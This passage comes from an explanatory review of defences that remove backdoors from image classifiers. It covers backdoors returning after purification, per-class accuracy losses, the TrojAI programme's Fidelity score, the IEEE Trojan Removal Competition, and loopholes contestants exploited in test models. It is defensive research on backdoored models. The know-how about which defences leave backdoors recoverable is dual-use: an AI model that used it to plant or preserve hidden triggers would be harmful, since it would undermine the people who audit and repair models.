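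*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) followed up by testing PAM on a wider range of attacks. After PAM, backdoors from BadNets, WaNet and Input-aware did not readily return, but PAM was unreliable against SIG, Refool (whose trigger looks like a reflection in glass) and the clean-label attack Narcissus. Models purified by BTI-DBF, ANP, RNP and SAU relearned their backdoors, which agrees with Min and colleagues' results for the two defences that both papers tested. The paper also introduces its own method, BI-BAU, for which the ASR after reactivation averaged 12.48%. The comparison comes from the inventors of a competing method, which is a reason for caution, but PAM's failures show that its original results depended partly on the choice of attacks.

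### Whether faster purification is easier to undo

Min and colleagues report no purification times, so their experiments don't directly show whether faster purification is easier to undo. The times in the NFT paper allow a rough comparison. In that paper, ANP was slower than FT-SAM, which was slower than I-BAU. On CIFAR-10, the slower the defence, the less of the backdoor returned after the extra training. But three defences are too few to establish a pattern, and the times and ASRs come from different experiments with different settings.

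Exact purification is evidence against a simple link between speed and stability. It was far more stable than FT-SAM and I-BAU, although it ran for the same 20 epochs and its ordinary fine-tuning needs less computation per epoch. It was more stable because it used knowledge of the trigger, and the other two methods' extra computing time did not compensate for lacking that knowledge. PAM's updates also need little computation, since each takes one gradient where FT-SAM takes two, but reconstructing the trigger beforehand takes additional time.

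If a purified model needs to be far from the backdoored one to be safe, the fastest defences could still leave it exposed, because they are designed to change little. FIP penalises changes to weights that matter for clean images, and its fast version can adjust only the singular values. NPD doesn't alter the original network at all, so removing its added layer restores the backdoored model. Min and colleagues didn't test FIP, NFT or NPD. Their test would give an especially well-controlled comparison of the fast and full versions of FIP, which have nearly the same ASR and accuracy but differ more than fourfold in running time.

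### Losses in single classes

Overall clean accuracy dilutes a loss confined to one class, and gains in other classes can cancel it altogether. Song and colleagues therefore compare the accuracy of each class before and after purification. For class $c$, with accuracy $A_c$, the preservation loss is

$$D_c = \max\big(0,\ A_c^{\text{before}} - A_c^{\text{after}}\big)$$

The worst-class preservation loss is the largest $D_c$. The tail preservation loss is the average of $D_c$ over the worst-affected fifth of the classes (two classes on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100). Reporting both shows whether the damage is isolated. If one model loses 30 points in a single class and another loses 30, 28, 26 and 24 points in four classes, their worst-class losses are equal but the second model has a much larger tail loss.

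Song and colleagues tested six defences against the BadNets, WaNet and Input-aware attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB. One of the defences, D3, deliberately moves the weights away from their backdoored values. Each defence produced several candidate models, such as ANP at different pruning thresholds or I-BAU after different numbers of rounds. The researchers discarded every candidate with an ASR above 10% and kept the remaining one with the highest clean accuracy. They looked at individual classes only after this selection. They ran each defence three times from the same backdoored model, using different clean images each time, and averaged the runs in which at least one candidate met the ASR limit.

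These are the results for BadNets on CIFAR-100, in percentage points except for ASR:

| Defence | ASR | Change in clean accuracy | Tail loss | Worst-class loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 3.74% | −0.55 | 6.53 | 16.00 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.81% | −0.58 | 7.05 | 13.67 |
| ANP | 5.73% | −1.91 | 12.43 | 52.00 |
| I-BAU | 0.77% | −4.60 | 17.25 | 29.00 |
| D3 | 2.06% | −7.72 | 18.22 | 29.67 |
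| NAD | 0.94% | −8.98 | 21.98 | 30.33 |

ANP reduces overall accuracy by only 1.91 points but accuracy in the worst class by 52 points. That class accounts for 0.52 points of the overall loss, more than a quarter. I-BAU, D3 and NAD reduce overall accuracy far more, but none of them reduces accuracy in any single class by as much.

The class that ANP damaged was the attacker's target class in all three runs, probably because some of the neurons ANP deletes help the model recognise real members of that class as well as the trigger. ASR doesn't measure this damage because it excludes images that truly belong to the target class. A defence that makes the model less likely to predict the target label for any image will therefore lower ASR, with very little loss of overall accuracy on a dataset with many classes. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks using Activation-Guided Model Editing* had already reported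 that removing a backdoor can harm the target class in particular, and added a step to repair this damage.

However, checking only the target class would miss most of the problem. In 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and defence, the target was never the worst-affected class. Against Input-aware on CIFAR-100, D3 reduced the ASR to 0.05% and raised clean accuracy by 0.72 points, but the worst-affected class lost an average of 25 points (24 to 26 across the three runs), while the target class lost only one. Different defences also tended to damage different classes, so a defender can't rely on a fixed list of vulnerable classes.

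On GTSRB, I-BAU removed the BadNets backdoor and lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point, but accuracy on one kind of traffic sign fell by 29 points. For a driver, that drop could matter much more than the small change in average accuracy.

The smaller losses need more caution than Song and colleagues give them, because the worst of many noisy results will look bad by chance. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class. Suppose purification changes whether the model is right on 15 of them in each class, with gains and losses equally likely. The accuracy of a typical class would then move up or down by about four points, the worst of the 100 classes would lose about ten points, and the tail loss would be about five points. Plain fine-tuning's worst-class loss of 9.00 points and tail loss of 3.27 points against WaNet could therefore be mostly chance, but the losses of 52 points for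 ANP and 25 points for D3 are too large for that. Repeating the purification only partly helps, because every run uses the same test images and the same original model.

The selection rule also affects the results. It favours the gentlest candidate that reduces the ASR to 10%, so a defender who required 1% might see larger losses. The rule also excludes failed runs from the averages. Plain fine-tuning and NAD never produced a qualifying model against Input-aware on any of the three datasets, so they have no preservation loss figure for that attack.

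### What the tests cost

Researchers can calculate robust accuracy and class losses with almost no extra work. Calculating an ASR already requires the model's prediction for every triggered test image, and robust accuracy only requires comparing those predictions with the true labels. Class losses come from the same predictions as clean accuracy, grouped by class. Researchers could start reporting both measures routinely now, and could calculate them for old experiments if they saved the predictions. The control for the trigger's own distortion requires a model with no backdoor, but one such model can be used for every attack and defence on a dataset.

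Testing whether the backdoor returns takes some extra training. On CIFAR-10, five epochs over 1,000 images means processing 5,000 images. Fast FIP processes 25,000 in 20.8 seconds, so at the same speed the test would take about four seconds, plus another pass over the triggered test images. Even with several repeats, the test is quick enough for any CIFAR-10 comparison. It takes longer on larger images, and researchers have to choose the number of triggered images carefully for each attack so that a clean model doesn't learn the backdoor too.

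For a defender, the main limit is the number of clean images. Checking per-class accuracy on 500 clean images before and after purification should take less than a second at that speed, so it adds almost nothing to purification time. But 500 held-out CIFAR-10 images include only 50 per class, so the standard error of a class accuracy of 90% is about four points. A defender could notice a collapse in a class's accuracy, but not a loss of five points. On CIFAR-100, 500 images give five per class, which is too few to detect most losses.

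Without the trigger, the defender can't measure robust accuracy or test whether the original backdoor returns. They could plant a second backdoor before purification, as *Pick your Poison* does for choosing settings, and run both tests on that one. A single purification run would then have to remove both backdoors, so the only extra time would be for planting the second one, plus a few seconds for the tests. A bad result would be a useful warning, but a good one would be weaker evidence, because a backdoor added by brief fine-tuning may be easier to remove completely than one learned throughout the original training.

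## Contests with fixed rules and hidden test models

When two teams publish different results for I-BAU, readers can't tell whether the settings, the backdoored models, the clean images or the machine caused the difference. A contest removes most of this doubt. The organisers train the models, keep the triggers secret and can run every entry on the same hardware under the same time limit. Each team enters its own method, so a defence won't score badly because a rival ran it carelessly. If the teams must also submit finished programs, they can't choose the pruning threshold that gives the lowest ASR on the test models.

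Two contests have applied this idea to removing backdoors: a round of the US government's TrojAI programme and the IEEE Trojan Removal Competition.

### How TrojAI ran its tests

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme to find ways of detecting backdoors (also called trojans) in finished models, and extended it to removal in 2022. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built most of the test models and ran the entries. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes the procedure and results. Two rounds dealt with removal, one on image classifiers in June 2024 and one on language models in October 2024.

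A team submits its program in a container, a single file with all the software the program needs. NIST runs the container on a virtual machine with ten processor cores, 128 GB of memory, one GPU and no network connection. The team cannot step in when something goes wrong or copy the hidden models. NIST replaced its V100 GPUs with faster A100s during the programme, so running times are comparable within a round but not always between rounds.

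According to NIST's *Submission* page for the detection rounds, TrojAI also required each program from the ninth round onwards to list the settings its developers had tuned and the permitted range of each. The program also needed a mode for relearning its internal values from a new set of models. A similar rule for purification papers would show readers how much tuning a defence needs.

### The removal task

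NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025), the public record of the June 2024 training data, lists 288 image classifiers, some with a backdoor. Reese and colleagues count 287 training models and 24 hidden test models. The NIST record for the test set also lists 288 models, but its description repeats the one for the training set, so 24 is more likely to be right.

Teams could use the training models to develop their methods. During the test, each program received a model with no label showing whether it had a backdoor. The rules for removal rounds also allow the organisers to supply some images, which may be clean or triggered, labelled or unlabelled. The program returns a repaired model, and NIST measures its accuracy on clean images and its ASR on triggered ones.

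An entry could also add a step that screens or alters each image before the model classifies it, though such a step is not purification. TrojAI created one track for methods that only change the weights and another for methods of any kind.

### How the Fidelity score works

TrojAI's main score for removal is called Fidelity:

$$\mathrm{Fidelity} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\mathrm{ACC}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ACC}_{\text{before}}}$$

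The first factor is the share of the attack that the defence removed, and the second is the share of clean accuracy that it kept. Reese estimated that some test models had an ASR of 90% to 95%, according to AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics. Suppose a defence lowers a ten-class model's ASR from 95% to 5% and its clean accuracy from 96% to 92%. The first factor is (95 − 5)/95, or 0.947, and the second is 92/96, or 0.958. Multiplying them gives a Fidelity of 0.908.

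The table compares this result with two bad outcomes for the same model.

| Outcome | ASR | Clean accuracy | Share of attack removed | Share of accuracy kept | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful removal | 95% → 5% | 96% → 92% | 0.947 | 0.958 | 0.908 |
| No change | 95% → 95% | 96% → 96% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ruined model | 95% → 0% | 96% → 10% | 1 | 0.104 | 0.104 |

An untouched backdoored model scores 0, whereas DER would give it 50%. Because Fidelity multiplies the two factors, a defence can't make up for a ruined model by removing the whole attack. The ruined model still scores slightly higher than the untouched one, but TrojAI also tests entries on models with no backdoor, which reverses the order. A clean model has no attack to remove, so TrojAI sets the first factor to 1, and Fidelity equals the share of accuracy kept. If half the test models are clean, a program that changes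 nothing averages 0.50, and one that ruins every model averages 0.10.

Dividing by the starting ASR also lets a defence get full marks against a weak attack, which is impossible with DER. The disadvantage is that small differences in ASR count for more against such an attack. If an attack starts at 20%, leaving an ASR of 10% halves the first factor, just as leaving 45% does for an attack that starts at 90%.

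Fidelity includes neither robust accuracy nor time.

### Results for image classifiers

Reese and colleagues use the June 2024 test models to compare a simple form of weight pruning with two versions of PSMA (permutation symmetric meta analysis), from the research institute SRI. PSMA is a second network that compares the classifier's internal activity for each image with its activity for a set of reference images. One version rejects suspicious images, and the other corrects the activity so that the classifier can still give the right label.

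| Method | ASR, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejecting images | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting activity | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 or 0.97 |

The final report gives the correcting version's Fidelity as 0.94 in the text and 0.97 in a table. A rough calculation supports 0.94. If the models started with an ASR and accuracy close to 100%, the correcting version scored about 0.93 × 0.96, or 0.89, on backdoored models and 0.98 on clean ones. With equal numbers of each, the average is 0.94. The same calculation gives 0.52 for pruning and 0.79 for the rejecting version, which match the published scores.

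If this is how the average works, pruning's score of 0.52 is hardly better than the 0.50 for returning every model unchanged. Pruning removed about three quarters of the attack from backdoored models but roughly halved the accuracy of clean ones, so a company that purified every model it downloaded would have been better off not pruning.

With 24 test models, presumably about 12 of them backdoored, one complete failure to remove a backdoor lowers the average by about 0.04. The two versions of PSMA differ by more than three times that amount, so one unusual model probably doesn't explain the gap. The difference between 0.94 and 0.97 is smaller than the effect of one such failure.

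These results provide little evidence about purification, because pruning is the only one of the three methods that changes the model's weights. SRI trained PSMA on 288 street-sign classifiers from an earlier TrojAI round, half of which had backdoors with patch triggers, using up to 20 clean and 20 triggered images per model. Most defenders lack such data, and a defender who had never seen a similar attack could not train PSMA this way.

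PSMA's results also depended on the source of its reference images. In a separate test on models from the earlier round, replacing 300 suitable images with 300 from another source raised the ASR from 17.8% to 29.0% and lowered the accuracy of backdoored models from 97.2% to 90.2%. Wei and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy when they purified models with unfamiliar images, but the ASR stayed low.

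Reese and colleagues describe two purification methods, SEAM and ETF-FT, as promising and say both seemed to do well on Fidelity. SEAM retrains the model on clean images with random labels, so that it forgets both its normal task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the normal task with correct labels. ETF-FT replaces the final layer's weights with a fixed symmetrical pattern and fine-tunes the other layers on a small clean set. The results table for the June 2024 round includes neither method, so their scores can't be compared with PSMA's.

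Reese and colleagues report a speed-up of up to 17.7 times over other methods for a third method, MergeGuard. MergeGuard merges neighbouring layers, which also makes the model smaller. A defender can't work out how long the method takes from a best-case ratio like this, and the ratio depends on which slower method the developers chose for comparison.

### The IEEE Trojan Removal Competition

The IEEE competition, also called TRC '22, covered only removal. The IEEE Computer Society (2023) announced the results in May 2023. The organisers scored entries on clean accuracy, ASR and "poisoned accuracy", another name for robust accuracy. Unlike Fidelity, this scoring penalised a defence for replacing the attacker's label with a different wrong one.

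A team from the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen won with HZZQ Defense. Its accuracy on triggered images was 98.14% and its ASR was 0.12%, which leaves 1.74% of triggered images with a wrong label other than the attacker's target. For FIP against SIG on CIFAR-10, that share was 43.90%. But the announcement doesn't give the winner's clean accuracy or the datasets and attacks behind the winning figures. An undefended CIFAR-10 model in BackdoorBench gets about 94% of ordinary images right, so the competition's images were probably easier to classify or its models better trained.

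Forty-four teams made 1,706 valid submissions, and six teams beat the published defences that the organisers used as baselines. The organisers concluded that many existing methods remove too much, which lowers the model's performance, because their developers don't measure accuracy on triggered images. They also concluded that many methods work only on certain datasets or network designs. Both conclusions agree with the tests of robust accuracy on SIG and with Abad and colleagues' results on ImageNet.

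The IEEE Computer Society advises against a general approach to removing backdoors for now. The evidence doesn't support this advice very well. Many older methods failed to generalise, but six teams did better in a competition that covered several network designs and kinds of data.

Efficiency was one of the organisers' stated aims, but none of the three scores measures it, so a defence that took a day per model would have scored the same as an equally accurate one that took a minute. The IEEE's announcement gives neither a running time for the winner nor a time limit.

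### Time limits as pass marks

TrojAI did limit running time in its early detection rounds. *K-Arm*, a method for finding backdoors, competed in them, and *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) lists the limits:

| Detection round | Hidden test models | Total time allowed | Average per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 24 hours | 14.4 minutes |
| 2 | 144 | 24 hours | 10 minutes |
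| 3 | 288 | 48 hours | 10 minutes |
| 4 | 288 | 48 hours | 10 minutes |

The time limit applied to the whole set of models, so a program could spend longer on difficult ones if it finished others quickly. Under the rules on the NIST submission page, a run stops when time is up, and every model the program hasn't reached gets a 50% probability of having a backdoor, so the team is scored as if it had guessed. In a removal round, the natural equivalent would be to score each unfinished model as unchanged, with a Fidelity of 0 if it has a backdoor and 1 if it doesn't.

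A time limit shows whether a defence finishes in time, but not how quickly. Going by Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 times, NPD (55 seconds), I-BAU, ANP, NAD and EP (132 seconds) would all pass a limit of ten minutes per model, even though EP took more than twice as long as NPD. Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning would fail, but Neural Cleanse would pass a 15-minute limit with less than four seconds to spare.

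Teams also have no reason to finish early. A team with a 55-second defence could use a ten-minute limit to try ten settings and keep the best model. This might improve the result, but the entry's running time would then depend more on the limit than on the method. Scoring entries by the time they take to reach a target would give teams a reason to stop sooner.

A hard limit on running time is still useful for excluding methods that need more computing power than most people have. The Anti-BAD Challenge's *Competition Rules*, for a contest on backdoored language models, require each solution to finish the test phase within 24 hours on a single A100 GPU.

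Reese and colleagues mention no time limit in their description of the removal rounds, but the leaderboard for the language-model round includes running times. The best entry had a Fidelity of 0.52 and took 18,863 seconds, or about 15 minutes for each of the 21 test models. Another took 68,276 seconds, about 54 minutes per model, and scored 0.22. Five of the seven entries took between 16,000 and 19,000 seconds, even though they removed very different amounts of the backdoors. This suggests that much of the time went on work common to all entries, such as loading and testing the models. If so, differences in the speed of the removal itself are hard to see in the total times.

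A contest can also reward teams for using few resources without counting this in the main score. The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge offered $500 for the best method developed with fewer than 50 training networks. This is again a pass mark, since a team that used ten networks would get no extra credit over one that used 49, but it gives teams a reason to limit how many they use.

### Fitting the organisers' attacks

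Teams can learn the organisers' habits from the training models even when the test triggers are hidden. If the training models all have patch triggers of similar sizes, a team can build a method that works well on such patches but fails on triggers that warp the image or add a faint pattern. The method will still score well on the hidden models, because the same people made them in the same way.

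Reese and colleagues tested whether programs from one detection round worked on the models from another. One team's programs did well in round 3, which they were designed for, but poorly on the models from rounds 2 and 4. Another team's programs handled a wider range of models with each round. Some early programs in round 4 were very accurate on the public training models but poor on the hidden ones. NIST warns on its *Results* page that a score applies only to the dataset used and does not indicate a method's general quality.

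Repeated submissions create another risk, because teams that see a score each time can adjust their programs to improve their results on the hidden models without ever seeing them. In the IEEE competition, teams made an average of 39 valid submissions each. A defender who purifies a downloaded model gets no such feedback.

TrojAI's detection rounds used a second hidden test set, the holdout, to check whether teams had fitted their programs to the first. In round 4, Reese and colleagues found no sign of this among the teams they examined, whose programs did about as well on both sets. The June 2024 removal round had no holdout, so the organisers could not make the same check.

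Teams can also exploit accidents in how the organisers made the models. After a participant found a loophole in the detection track's models in the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, the organisers published an *Addition to the competition rules*. It bans the use of clues such as differences in Python classes or in a counter that some layers keep during training. Such clues can distinguish the organisers' clean models from their backdoored ones but would be useless on anyone else's models. The loophole affected only detection, but a removal program could use a similar clue to identify clean models and leave them unchanged, so that they lose no accuracy.

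### Classifiers in real use

The models in TrojAI and the IEEE competition were test cases, as were those in the papers by inventors and independent teams. None of these sources therefore gives figures for the time, ASR drop or loss of accuracy when an organisation purifies a classifier it is already using.

A full set of figures would be hard to collect, because the owner of a suspect classifier could not measure the ASR without the trigger. Reese and colleagues conclude that current methods can reduce the threat from a backdoor but can't guarantee its complete removal. The owner would therefore know how long purification took, but not whether it had removed the backdoor.
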